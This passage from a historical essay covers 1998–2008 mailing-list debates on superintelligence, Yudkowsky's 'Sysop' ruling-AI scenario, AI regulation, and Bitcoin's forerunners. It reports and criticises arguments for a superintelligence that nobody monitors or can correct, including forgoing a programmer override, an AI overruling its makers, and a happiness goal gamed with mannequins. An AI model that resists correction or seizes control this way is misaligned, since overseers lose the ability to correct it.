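This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be predicted, but it isn't reassuring. Insects got their models through natural selection, as those that behaved wrongly died off over many generations. Humans would have no such history when they first met a superintelligence. Even a correct prediction may not save them, just as a butterfly that dodges the net still dies when the farmer ploughs the meadow.

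The next question was speed. Vinge had suggested that because computers run simulations faster than brains can, progress might look almost vertical by human standards. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors behind it, and raised two objections from the record of economic growth:

- Growth sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains ran at the same speed throughout.
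- Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, and growth hardly changed.

Finney answered the first by saying that many things affect growth, and faster processors could still be one of them. In answer to the second, he estimated that all the world's computers in 1998 together had far less power than all the world's brains, so he did not expect them to affect the growth figures yet. But their total power was growing, both because computing power per chip doubled regularly (Moore's law) and because people could afford more machines. He predicted that computers would supply most of the combined total within a few decades, and would later have thousands, then millions, then billions of times the power of humanity. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as human ones, he thought their ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

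Hanson replied that even on these assumptions the total would double perhaps every two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's singularity. At that rate, computers would reach a thousand times humanity's power about twenty years after matching it, and a million times after forty. This would be a soft takeoff, but still extraordinarily fast compared with the world economy, which has recently taken about twenty years to double.

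Hanson's objections show that processor speed alone does not set the rate of growth. They are little help in predicting what happens when machines do the research themselves, since the historical record contains no such period. Finney took for granted in his estimate that computers would have methods as good as human ones, though nobody knew how to achieve this.

### An argument that ran to infinity

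Hanson thought the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth was in an essay by Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen. Human researchers take about two years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers were computers as capable as people, the first doubling would still take two years, but they would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing power would become infinite after four years.

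Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to drive the doublings. If it was all of humanity's, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion as the population grew. The world's population had tripled since 1930, and the doubling time had not shortened to match. If it was only hardware researchers' thinking, nobody would expect twice as many of them to halve the doubling time.

The result depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before. If each takes *k* times as much thinking as the last, the time per doubling shrinks as long as *k* is less than 2. At exactly 2, the faster researchers just keep up with the harder problems, and computers go on doubling every two years. Above 2, progress slows. Yudkowsky had set *k* at 1, where every doubling is equally hard. Hanson's objections suggest a higher value, but neither had figures to show whether it was above or below 2.

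Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, attacked a different assumption in the essay, that its human researchers had "constant, unenhanced minds". Real engineers had for years used each generation of chips to design the next, and the result so far was steady doubling. Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

Yudkowsky gave up the calculation at once, saying he had meant it to illustrate feedback, not to describe a plausible course of events. He kept the conclusion because he expected nanotechnology, quantum computing and better minds, not just faster ones, to produce several sharp jumps. Another reason was his belief that, with as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.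 His confidence did not answer Hanson's question about how growth depends on research effort. The two debated the question again, at much greater length, in 2008.

### Vinge's ranking and Sullivan's markets

Vinge answered through Hanson on 16 September. He reduced his claim to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept advancing for another few years, and that the progress which followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He then ranked the possibilities, remarking that it was foolish to bet:

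1. a very hard takeoff, spread across many small connected devices;
2. no singularity, because people never learn to manage complicated software;
3. amplified human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its machines are merging into a single organism, which Vinge expected to be gentle.

Vinge gave no probabilities and little argument, so the list shows only what he believed. His first choice combined a sudden change with a system that has no central machine, whereas extropians who preferred decentralization tended to imagine gradual change. But many small devices could overtake humanity as quickly as one big computer. Distributing a system also doesn't determine who controls it. Vinge added three days later that in such systems it might be hard to say where one mind ended and another began.

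Hanson gave up on the focused discussion and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which a mathematician, an economist and a programmer each see the singularity in terms of their own trade. Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin, and that the result confirmed Bostrom's prediction of a singleton.

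Sullivan made the most original contribution on 13 September, arguing that superintelligence already existed in the form of markets and firms. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies make them. Language, prices and law let people combine into groups that can do what no member could do alone, and then separate and recombine, as they do in Silicon Valley. A chief executive is only human but bases decisions on work that no single mind could have done. Sullivan thought that linking brains directly would transform individual lives but change little at the level of markets and firms, because the West already used the same process. An economist might see only "a modest increase in GNP" while people merged into a common pool of thought.

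Sullivan extended Hayek's point about knowledge to intelligence. He was right that organization can produce ability far beyond one person's without a ruler. But every existing firm is limited by its humans, who think at human speed and can refuse orders or leave. A company staffed by fast, obedient machines would not have these limits, so Sullivan's examples can't show that the next kind of superintelligence would be as easy to live with as the market.

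### The young Yudkowsky's plan

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence before someone destroyed the world with another technology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) considered nanotechnology the most likely cause of human extinction. Engineering at the scale of atoms might give armies weapons that could sterilize the Earth. He proposed creating at least one mind smarter than any human, "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". He set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005.

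He thought an artificial mind would need a huge amount of original programming, too much for any single team to pay for. His plan was to spread the work:

1. A small group designs the core of the system, which he called Aicore, and publishes the source code. Volunteers test and improve it, as they had done with the operating system Linux.
2. Businesses adopt it as a tool for writing software. Humans have a part of the brain for vision but none for computer code, so Yudkowsky compared a programmer to a blind painter. An AI that spotted errors in code could save a great deal of money.
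3. The savings create an industry. Companies improve the AI for their own purposes, and some of their improvements return to the shared code.
4. A funded team uses the result to build a "seed AI". It starts out less intelligent than a human and improves itself in the way Good had described.
5. The team runs the final version, the "Last Program", on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky had at first meant to spread it across computers on the internet, but he dropped that idea, and later the open-source one as well.

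Yudkowsky was right about the market for AI that helps programmers, which was a large industry by 2026. Leading AI companies used such tools to build their next models. However, he misjudged how people would make the AI. He had dismissed the hope of getting a mind from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, but the systems of 2026 came from fairly general training methods and enormous computing power. The nanotechnological weapons that justified the hurry have not appeared.

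The plan was decentralized, with thousands of volunteers and firms doing the work, but it might end with one machine powerful enough to overrule everybody. Two of Yudkowsky's posts from 1999, both with "Voting for Libertarians" in the signature, suggest that he expected the public to play little part. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, had written that reaching the singularity meant crossing a sea of turmoil. On 30 August Yudkowsky replied that it would take only a worldwide computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory connected to the internet, and "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". Two days later he explained that 2020 was his estimate for AI "if I'm not running things".

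Yudkowsky did not see this as a seizure of power, because he did not believe that anyone would hold the power. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) rejected the idea that the first group to succeed would control the universe. He expected the forces involved to be so much greater than any human, "like a tidal wave washing across a pond", that differences between people would not matter. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who works to create greater-than-human intelligence, but excluded anyone who wants a private singularity, just as "libertarian" excludes someone who wants liberty only for himself.

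The comparison is less reassuring than he made it sound, because libertarians want each person to be free to choose, while he asked only that everyone share the same fate, which he allowed might be extinction. His optimism depended on the belief that a superintelligent being would also be "super-ethical", in a way people would recognize as kindness and love. In the same document, he recalled having once been sure of this. If it was true, safety required no special work, and each year of delay added to the risk that nanotechnology would kill everyone. Without that belief, his plan amounted to handing the world to a machine whose goals nobody had checked.

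### Agreement about government and delay

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about almost everything that would happen after the first machine matched a human, but both expected government to make matters worse. Hanson feared that panicked politicians would ban uploading. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, or "evade those regulations if they are successful", and thought the open-source project might have to move to Australia or even China. This distrust of government was typical of the movement. In 2000 Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* described extropians as people who wanted every technology as soon as possible and no governments at all.

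Hanson distrusted government less than Yudkowsky did. His scenario needed courts to enforce the uploads' loans, and he accepted a tax as second best. Yudkowsky hoped that politicians would not notice until it was too late to interfere.

They also had different reasons for not slowing down. Yudkowsky thought delay would let a worse technology arrive first. Hanson objected to delaying uploading in particular, and said in a footnote that delaying nanotechnology would probably make its arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up. By the same reasoning, a pause in AI would make the eventual change more abrupt if computers kept improving while the last piece of software was missing, and less abrupt if people used the time to prepare.

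## The dispute over a ruling superintelligence, 2000 to 2004

Yudkowsky's 1999 plan ended with one machine more powerful than everybody else, and in March 2000 he told the extropian list what he expected it to do. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator of a shared computer. It would run the security of the physical world so that nobody could harm anyone else, and would otherwise leave people alone. Subscribers who distrusted every central authority argued with him about it for nearly two years.

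The Sysop would work much like a computer's operating system. A word processor cannot write to the disk directly, so it sends a request to the operating system, which checks that the program has permission and then does the writing. The set of requests a program may make is called an API, or application programming interface. In the Sysop scenario people, many of them by then uploaded and greatly enhanced, would act on the outside world only through a "Sysop API". The Sysop would let someone build a house but not take a neighbour apart. In a passage that D. den Otter, his main opponent that month, quoted back to him, Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel restrictive, because any goal that did not conflict with the Sysop's own would be as easy to reach as if you were the Sysop.

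According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger's recollection, he also presented the idea to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001.

### The case for a Sysop

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened an old argument with den Otter, who put personal survival ahead of everything else. He did not ask den Otter to be less selfish. Yudkowsky maintained that the right course was the same for an egoist and an altruist. Put in order, the argument he made that month goes like this:

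1. Some minds will become far more powerful than humans, and nobody will be able to coerce or outrun one. Leaving the planet might save you from nanotechnological weapons, but even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough from a hostile superintelligence.
2. In the physical world, attack beats defence.
3. Independent superhuman minds would therefore fight until only one was left. If a thousand people upgrade themselves, each has a 0.1% chance of being the survivor.
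4. The prize is not worth the risk, because nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much matter. All thousand would do better to share the solar system under a treaty.
5. A treaty needs an enforcer, and humans cannot safely do the job, alone or in committees. Evolution made them corruptible, and nobody can look inside another person's mind to check. Uploading them would not help.
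6. An AI has no such ancestry, so programmers could build one that keeps the peace without wanting anything for itself. If everyone lives inside software that it runs, defence can beat attack after all.
7. Since everyone will need a Sysop eventually, waiting only adds risk. An enemy might strike first, or governments might ban self-improving AI, and about 150,000 people die every day in the meantime.

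The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Yudkowsky supported only by citing "the historical trend". But defenders behind castle walls or in trenches often had the advantage, and Dai had told the same list in 1997 that encryption lets a weak party hold off a strong one.

Yudkowsky also put numbers on the choice, telling a subscriber who posted as "sayke" that a Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, but that this was better than 0.1%. Den Otter asked where the figures came from. The 0.1% is each mind's chance of survival if a thousand equal minds fight until one is left. But if there is some probability *q* that they find a way to live together, each mind's chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)/1000, which reaches 30% when *q* is just under 0.3. Yudkowsky was in effect treating *q* as zero. When sayke suggested that mutually assured destruction might keep the peace, Yudkowsky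 answered, without giving a reason, that it would not work for nanotechnology and certainly not for superhuman minds.

### Who monitors the Sysop?

Den Otter objected to relying on a technology with a mind of its own. He saw nanotechnology and uploading as tools, but compared a superhuman AI to a genie that might grant a thousand wishes or send you straight to hell. He argued that a flaw in the original design might turn it into almost anything, and by then nobody would be strong enough to stop it. He asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" and compared the plan to a government that fitted everyone with a chip to stop them hurting each other. He argued that most people on the list would hate that, and saw no reason for them to accept it from a machine.

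Yudkowsky answered that the chip was unacceptable because humans would run it. He argued that extropians distrusted government because of its record, which human beings had made, and that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women. He had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it because he thought the anxiety it caused would do more damage than the lack of one. So nobody would monitor the Sysop. "We'll just have to get it right the first time," he wrote, meaning that the design had to be able to tolerate flaws.

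This answer is reasonable about corruption but poor about error, because a well-meaning ruler that has misunderstood something is just as hard to remove. When den Otter raised the possibility of a simple glitch, Yudkowsky only accepted responsibility for estimating the odds honestly. His answer about corruption is also weaker now, because it assumed that programmers would design the mind from scratch. The leading AI systems of the 2020s learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they could pick up human habits without having human ancestors.

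Yudkowsky told sayke to think of the Sysop as an "awesomely powerful tool", not a rival agent. But he also held that nobody could coerce an advanced mind, and a tool that refuses correction is an agent in the way that worried den Otter. When sayke asked to be the enforcer instead, Yudkowsky replied that sayke was "an agent, not a tool."

He also did not promise that the Sysop would keep following its instructions. He thought that a mind above a certain level of intelligence might discover an objectively correct morality, and his instructions to protect humans were a default in case it found none. He considered having the AI stop before it got that far, upload everyone, and give them a few thousand subjective millennia of enjoyment. But he doubted that it would stop, because it would reason that with a little more intelligence it could be sure whether stopping was right.

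Den Otter would accept a temporary Sysop in a desperate situation, such as grey goo (a mass of self-copying nanomachines) already consuming the planet. Yudkowsky replied on 26 March that the situation was already that desperate. More had made much the same concession about dictatorship to Bostrom in 1997, and both disagreements were ultimately about the odds.

A year later, in a thread called "Sysop vs. Liberty", Jim Fehlinger pointed out that eternity is a long time for a guardian to stay sane. He asked whether someone could take their own computing hardware and leave, alone or with a friend, and whether all the Sysop's clients could agree to get rid of it. Yudkowsky said that nobody would program the machine to be a Sysop. A Friendly superintelligence would take on the role if it judged this best, and would give it up if the arrangement broke down. People could then leave in a lifeboat,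 he said, though torture and child abuse might return to the universe.

He did not say whether they could leave while everything was working. His own second premise gives the Sysop a reason to refuse, because an independent mind beyond its reach might return armed. That matters to anyone who admires the private law Bell described, in which dissatisfied customers restrain a protection firm by switching to another.

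### A world market as guardian

In September 2000 Alexander Bokov, another subscriber, proposed an alternative that suited extropian politics much better. He imagined online shops, auctions, discussion sites and email growing together until the network became an entity in its own right, which he called the EarthWeb, after a novel by Marc Stiegler. Frantz (1999), in *Earthweb, by Marc Stiegler*, described the novel to a cryptography list. Its characters do business under pseudonyms with lasting reputations, and anonymous bets on idea futures guide their decisions as something called Shiva V comes to destroy the world. Bokov was aware of his own bias toward markets. In *Bugs in free markets*, Bokov (2000) noticed after an evening with fellow transhumanists that they had proposed a market for everything, including traffic lights and airline seats.

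Bokov accepted that an AI would be more capable than the EarthWeb. But he thought the EarthWeb would be easier to build, would be friendly to human goals by definition, and might be enough to prevent a disaster.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, granted that such a network could accumulate thousands of flashes of genius where one person has a few. He would not call it a superintelligence, because each flash would still have to fit inside one human head. His main objection was about enforcement. A guardian has to think of a good plan, invent the technology for it, and make sure people use the technology for that plan. He thought a public, distributed network would have the most trouble with the last step.

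He also doubted the betting, because idea futures take time to reward good judgement. Suppose informed bettors start with 1% of the money, and each settled question doubles their holdings relative to everyone else's. They need seven settled questions before they hold more than half. This is not a major obstacle for bets on elections or the weather, but the world may get only one chance to find out whether a superintelligence is friendly. If it is not, nobody will survive to collect their winnings.

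Bokov and Yudkowsky both imagined a layer of software that controls matter, which they called a MatterOS. Bokov tried to answer the point about enforcement by suggesting that the MatterOS could do the enforcing. He asked what difference it would then make whether one AI or a consensus of markets and reputations controlled it. Yudkowsky replied that the MatterOS would itself have to be superintelligent. Programmers could not yet make Java programs secure, so he did not expect them to secure a solar system. He also would not trust any group of humans with that much power, least of all everyone on the planet. He expected the first EarthWeb to be "six billion people shouting their prejudices at top volume".

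In the same message he said he had given up his own decentralized plans for building an AI because there were "too many ways it could all go wrong".

Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, found this more arrogant than building the AI in the first place. She asked what right a small group had to keep back technology that others could use, and why its members thought they could manage without outsiders checking their work. Yudkowsky had called superintelligence "solid" and the EarthWeb "air and shadow". Atkins replied that the builders of an AI know only what they put in at the start, and that an EarthWeb could include software agents as well as people. She wondered whether people living under a protector would grow any wiser, or would just have less reason to try.

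Her point about secrecy should have mattered to cryptographers, who trust a cipher only after outsiders have tried to break it. But an outsider who can check an AI's design may also be able to run it, and a careless group might then finish first.

### Power that nobody uses

Samantha Atkins was still uneasy in May 2001, when she wrote that many extropians found the Sysop "a little too pat and fraught with danger". Yudkowsky quoted her a passage from his new book-length work on AI design, in which he argued that the first AI to improve itself beyond the human level would improve so quickly that it would have almost absolute physical power. But it would not have to use that power to rule. Humans have evolved to abuse power, he wrote, so among humans the only practical way to be free is to make sure nobody can interfere with you. A mind without that tendency could hold unlimited power and never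 use it in any way people would find obnoxious.

Yudkowsky measured freedom by the percentage of a person's actions that go ahead without interference, and by that standard a considerate Sysop leaves people almost perfectly free. Den Otter had written that being "completely at someone's/something's mercy is never a good idea". On that view, a slave with a kind master is still a slave, and nobody under a Sysop is free, however well it behaves. More information about the machine would not settle the argument, because the two men defined freedom differently.

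Yudkowsky published the full work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in June 2001. He defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He argued that the design could not depend on the AI staying limited or believing something false, because neither would last. He thought it safest to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

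He did not want to give it a list of orders. He imagined a country where driving on the left or the right has become a bitter political issue. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct the cars accordingly. Ideally, it would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

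This was a large change from his earlier hope that any superintelligence would turn out to be kind, because its makers now had to build the kindness in. But they were also supposed to build a machine that would overrule them all when it judged them mistaken, and if the machine itself was mistaken, they would have no obvious way to correct it.

### Whether a ruler could know enough

Anders Sandberg argued in August 2001 that no Sysop could know enough to govern. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute had asked what the stable state of the future could be "if not Sysop or total death", since a single Blight, the monster from Vinge's novel, could kill everyone. Sandberg replied, "Stable states are dead states." He preferred a society that keeps growing and changing, where disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge.

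He argued that an enlightened despot needs accurate information about what everybody wants, which no human ruler can have. An AI might, but it would have to handle about as much information as the whole society does. As the society grew more complex, its ruler would have to grow too. Either the ruler would limit growth, or the society would end up inside a system that spent most of its resources watching itself.

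Brian Atkins answered that the Sysop only had to be as intelligent as the most complex single being in its territory. After examining something new, it would keep the "recipe", and it could send copies of itself wherever they were needed. He expected a fairly steady cost, like that of electricity or government. He compared the Sysop to the American Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it.

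Suppose the Sysop must perform *m* operations for each one that the society performs. Its share of all computing is then *m*/(1 + *m*), which is about 5% if *m* is 0.05 and 50% if *m* is 1. If *m* stays constant, that share does not change, however fast the society grows. Sandberg's dilemma arises only if *m* rises above 1. It might well do so, because harm often comes from what people do to each other or together, which Atkins left out when he considered only the most complex individual. Six billion people make about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and doubling the population quadruples that number. But most pairs never interact, so a Sysop could ignore them. Neither Sandberg nor Atkins estimated *m*.

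Sandberg also warned of threats that no finite computation could recognize in advance. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish, and the same limit applies to telling whether a program will ever do something harmful. Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself, but a simulation shows only what happens while it runs. A better answer would have been that a Sysop standing between every mind and the outside world does not need to predict a harmful act, because it can refuse the request when it comes. It still could not stop harms that nobody recognizes until it is too late, and against those Sandberg preferred to have people spread out and free to try different things.

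A machine larger than the society it governs would escape most of the difficulties that More had listed for human planners, because it would have the computing power and every action would pass through it. Hayek's point would still hold for knowledge that does not exist yet, such as what people will want once they have tried something new. That is a serious problem for anyone planning a whole economy, but Hayek accepted a state that enforces general rules, and Yudkowsky was not proposing to plan an economy. When Eugene Leitl asked how many operations it would take to survey every possible course of society and pick the best, Yudkowsky replied that he wanted a Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights".

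Hayek's argument therefore does not rule out a Sysop that only prevents harm, although even this Sysop would have to know people well enough to tell a boxing match from an assault. Hayek explained why a ruler without knowledge governs badly. His argument offers no protection against a ruler that has the knowledge but the wrong aims, which would be much harder to resist.

Sandberg thought that an article in *Extropy* had already discussed much of this. The article was about "nanarchy", the extropians' word for law enforcement by automatic machines that no human controls. Atkins had not seen it and asked whether anyone had a link.

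### Giving up the technology, or regulating it

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had another answer to the fear that a few people could kill everybody. In *Wired* in the spring of 2000, he proposed giving up the most dangerous research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He worried most about things that copy themselves, because a single release could spread across the world.

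The magazine reached the list in the same week as the argument with den Otter. Ken Clements, who had read the essay, expected it to be "a watershed event". Another subscriber, who had not read it, thought extropians should ask what Joy wanted to save. Like Joy, they did not want grey goo or an engineered plague, but they accepted that humanity might change beyond recognition. Moravec thought it would be no tragedy if robots replaced humans altogether, as children succeed their parents. The subscriber suspected that the usual horror at this idea was "mindless genetic programming talking".

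Max More criticized Joy more sharply in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accusing him of not knowing the earlier work on these dangers and of having unrealistic ideas about relinquishment. In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), More told the press that giving up the technologies was unethical and would not help anyone survive. Vinge had pointed out in 1993 that a ban leaves the work to whoever ignores it. Stopping those people would take an authority able to inspect every workshop on earth, so relinquishment would require a central power much like the one extropians disliked in the Sysop. Sandberg rejected both relinquishment and the Sysop, and thought they were popular because they were easy to state.

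Ben Goertzel objected to the movement's lack of compassion. In *The Extropian Creed* he recalled Moravec telling an interviewer in 1993 that the social effects of robots were largely irrelevant, because people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. Goertzel also reported that Yudkowsky's libertarianism came partly from learning as a boy that loving people who want to help can do a lot of damage because they do not understand. That is an argument against benevolent rulers of every kind, and Yudkowsky could exempt the Sysop only by assuming that a superintelligence would understand.

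Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wanted elected governments to take charge of AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he predicted that rich organizations would build the most powerful AI and give it their own values. Corporations would have it pursue profit, and governments would have it pursue political and military power. He thought only a public movement and a regulator could make these organizations protect everyone else.

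Yudkowsky replied that the danger was accident. He argued that anyone who could reliably give an AI values could easily make them fair to all of humanity, and that anyone else would destroy the world whatever they had intended. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote. He attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected them all. Two have held up well so far: that an AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, and that many organizations improve at roughly the same rate. By December 2026 several companies had models of similar strength, and no single AI was far ahead of the rest. But Yudkowsky was right to reject the assumption that an official could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

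He then asked Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds, and said that this challenge had defeated every previous supporter of AI regulation. Hibbard tried:

- **The rule.** Any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations a second must start with human happiness as its only goal. A program trained to read faces, voices and body language would measure the happiness. Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10¹⁵.
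- **Enforcement.** Inspectors would join the design teams, and an international body would work like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Powerful chips would detect when they were part of a large cluster working on one problem, and would stop unless the owner had a certificate.

May had argued that an effective ban on encryption would require intrusive control over nearly every computer. Hibbard was willing to accept such control over fast computers, and noted that only a few factories make chips, even though chips are everywhere. His threshold for a fast computer would need revising, since a single AI chip can now reach it.

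In a passage Hibbard quoted in his next reply, Yudkowsky said that drugged people would satisfy this goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He said the AI would behave well until it was strong enough to replace the humans. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and useful work. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. This is a good reason to expect that the AI could tell people from mannequins, but it does not show that the AI would prefer people, because the goal rewards the signs of happiness. Yudkowsky's objection defeats Hibbard's goal but not the inspectors or the chip controls, which could be used with a better goal.

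Yudkowsky added that there was "no divine right of democracy". Hibbard thought this contempt for ordinary voters resembled what he had heard from Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Collective Volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard called the proposal an improvement but said it still gave too little weight to politics before the singularity.

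In 2004, More stated the extropian view of regulation in its most general form, the Proactionary Principle. He wrote it in response to the precautionary principle, under which people who want to introduce a risky technology must first show that it is safe. More put the burden on those who want to restrict the technology. He said they should rely on science rather than public fear, count the benefits lost through delay, and keep their measures proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm. More and Vita-More included a chapter on the principle in their 2013 anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*.

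Keeping restrictions proportionate to the risk does not always mean moving fast. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing six billion people amounts to six million expected deaths, which would justify severe restrictions. The principle also works best where people can learn from their mistakes. If Yudkowsky was right that a superintelligence has to be built correctly the first time, people could not learn from a failure.

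### The Singularity Institute, SL4 and the end of the Sysop

In March 2000 Yudkowsky signed his posts as a member of the Extropy Institute. By September he was a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Goertzel traced that institute's origins to discussions on Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian" mailing list. Yudkowsky invited Bokov to continue the EarthWeb debate on a new list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can consider calmly.

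The Sysop soon embarrassed the institute. Sandberg had warned that outsiders would hear only that transhumanists wanted "to make a computer to rule the world". Brian Atkins told him that the institute had removed almost every reference to the Sysop from its website months earlier. The institute now spoke of a "Transition Guide", an AI that would develop nanotechnology safely and help humanity through the singularity.

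Changing the name did not stop the criticism, even on SL4. On 7 December 2001 Atkins told Jeff Bone, a subscriber, that the institute was "not about building a Sysop". It wanted to create a mind with a low risk of unfriendliness and let that mind decide what to become. Atkins argued that if the mind stayed friendly, it would become only something worth the risk. Bone thought this was circular. He also pointed to what fear had done to civil liberties in the three months since the September 11 attacks, and doubted that anyone should ask a superintelligence for safety when people disagree about what "safe" means. He said he was still rooting for the institute until somebody had a better plan.

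Yudkowsky had abandoned the scenario on the extropian list the day before, writing "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." Robert Bradbury, a subscriber, had complained of "court politics", in which people could develop only as fast as an overlord allowed. Yudkowsky replied in capital letters that the Sysop scenario had nothing to do with the singularity, the institute or Friendly AI. He said it was one possible outcome, given certain assumptions, and that he had given up on it because too many people, "including Extropian Elders", insisted on picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief. He thought a superintelligence's motives could be as dependable as a law of physics.

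He withdrew the description but kept the reasoning behind it. In a post that Yudkowsky forwarded to the list a few minutes later, he called the Sysop a prediction and left the choice to the first Friendly superintelligence. He wrote that everyone in the universe might be able to have unrestricted technology without anybody getting hurt. "But if not," he added, "we know what to do about it."

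## How Bitcoin's forerunners divided on AI risk, 1998 to 2014

While Yudkowsky was defending and then withdrawing his Sysop proposal, Wei Dai, Nick Szabo and Hal Finney, who subscribed to the same lists, were working on money that no authority would run. They shared much of their politics but came to different views of superintelligence. Dai decided that people should delay AI because they were not clever enough to make it safe. Szabo thought the idea of a general superintelligence was confused. Finney seems never to have settled on a position.

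### Money without a trusted party

Digital coins are easy to copy, so something has to stop people spending the same coin twice. In Chaum's system a bank did this by keeping a list of spent coins, but a bank can fail, issue too much money or obey a government that tells it to close.

Dai announced b-money to the Cypherpunks list in November 1998. In b-money, every participant keeps a record of how much money belongs to each public key. To pay someone, the owner of a key signs and broadcasts a message, and everyone updates their record. Anyone can create money by solving a computing problem that has no other use, and the amount they receive reflects what the computing cost. The scheme works only if everyone receives the same messages at the same time. Otherwise a cheat could tell half the network about one payment and the other half about another. Dai considered this version impractical and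 also described a second one, in which a smaller group of servers keeps the accounts and puts down deposits that they lose if they cheat.

Szabo worked out bit gold at about the same time and described it on his blog in 2005. A user takes a public string of digits and solves a puzzle based on it that takes a lot of computing to solve but very little to check. Several independent services timestamp the solution, a register spread over many computers records its owner, and the solution supplies the string for the next puzzle. Because computers keep getting faster, later solutions would be easier to produce, so Szabo expected dealers to sort solutions into bundles of equal value. He admitted that someone with a secret advance in computer design could flood the market before anyone noticed.

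Finney released a working system, reusable proofs of work, in 2004. Programmers already had tokens that proved a computer had done some work, but each could be used only once. Finney's server accepted a token, marked it as spent and issued a new one of equal value, which the holder could pass on. Users would normally have to trust whoever ran the server, so Finney ran the program on a tamper-resistant IBM processor that could certify exactly what code it was running. Users then had to trust IBM instead of Finney, and the server could still break down.

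Bitcoin removed the server. Its inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, published the design in October 2008. It works like this:

1. Users broadcast signed payments.
2. Computers called miners gather the payments into a block. Each block includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an old block without changing every later one.
3. Miners race to find a number that brings their own block's fingerprint below a target. Only trial and error works. The winner broadcasts the block and earns new coins.
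4. The other miners check the block and build on it. If two versions of the history exist, they follow the one that took more work.

The software adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. Faster machines therefore produce hardly any extra coins in the long run, which prevents the glut that worried Szabo.

To reverse a payment, an attacker has to redo the block containing it and all the later ones while the honest miners keep adding more. If the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power, with *q* below one half, and is *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is (*q*/(1 − *q*))ᶻ. An attacker with a tenth of the power who is six blocks behind has about a 1 in 530,000 chance. An attacker with more than half the power always catches up eventually.

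Szabo held that trusted third parties are security holes, a maxim discussed in his interview *Nick Szabo on Cypherpunks, Money and Bitcoin* (McCormack, 2019). Anyone who believes this about banks has more reason to believe it about a singleton. A bank's customers can move their money or go to court, but people under a singleton have no rival to turn to and no court that can overrule it.

Bitcoin does not offer a way around a singleton, because it works only while nobody controls most of the computing power. Miners lack the enormous advantage that encryption gives a defender, so together they must keep outspending any attacker. A superintelligence that ran most of the world's computers would still need people's keys to spend their coins, but it could reverse its own payments and block everyone else's.

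### One project or a whole economy

A few weeks after Nakamoto's paper appeared, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 1998 argument, this time on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog for which Finney also wrote. They now disagreed mainly about whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

In *Economics of the Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum that June, Hanson forecast a change more dramatic than the arrival of farming or industry, each of which had made the economy grow many times faster. After this third jump, an economy that had doubled every 15 years might double in weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. He thought innovation consisted mostly of many small improvements, which firms buy from one another, copy and combine, so a team that shared its tools and knowledge would beat one that worked alone.

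Yudkowsky expected one AI project to pull ahead of the others. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans control the planet. He concluded that a modest improvement in a mind's design could make it enormously more capable. He also thought that an AI that improved itself as Good had described could provide for itself most of what a firm has to buy.

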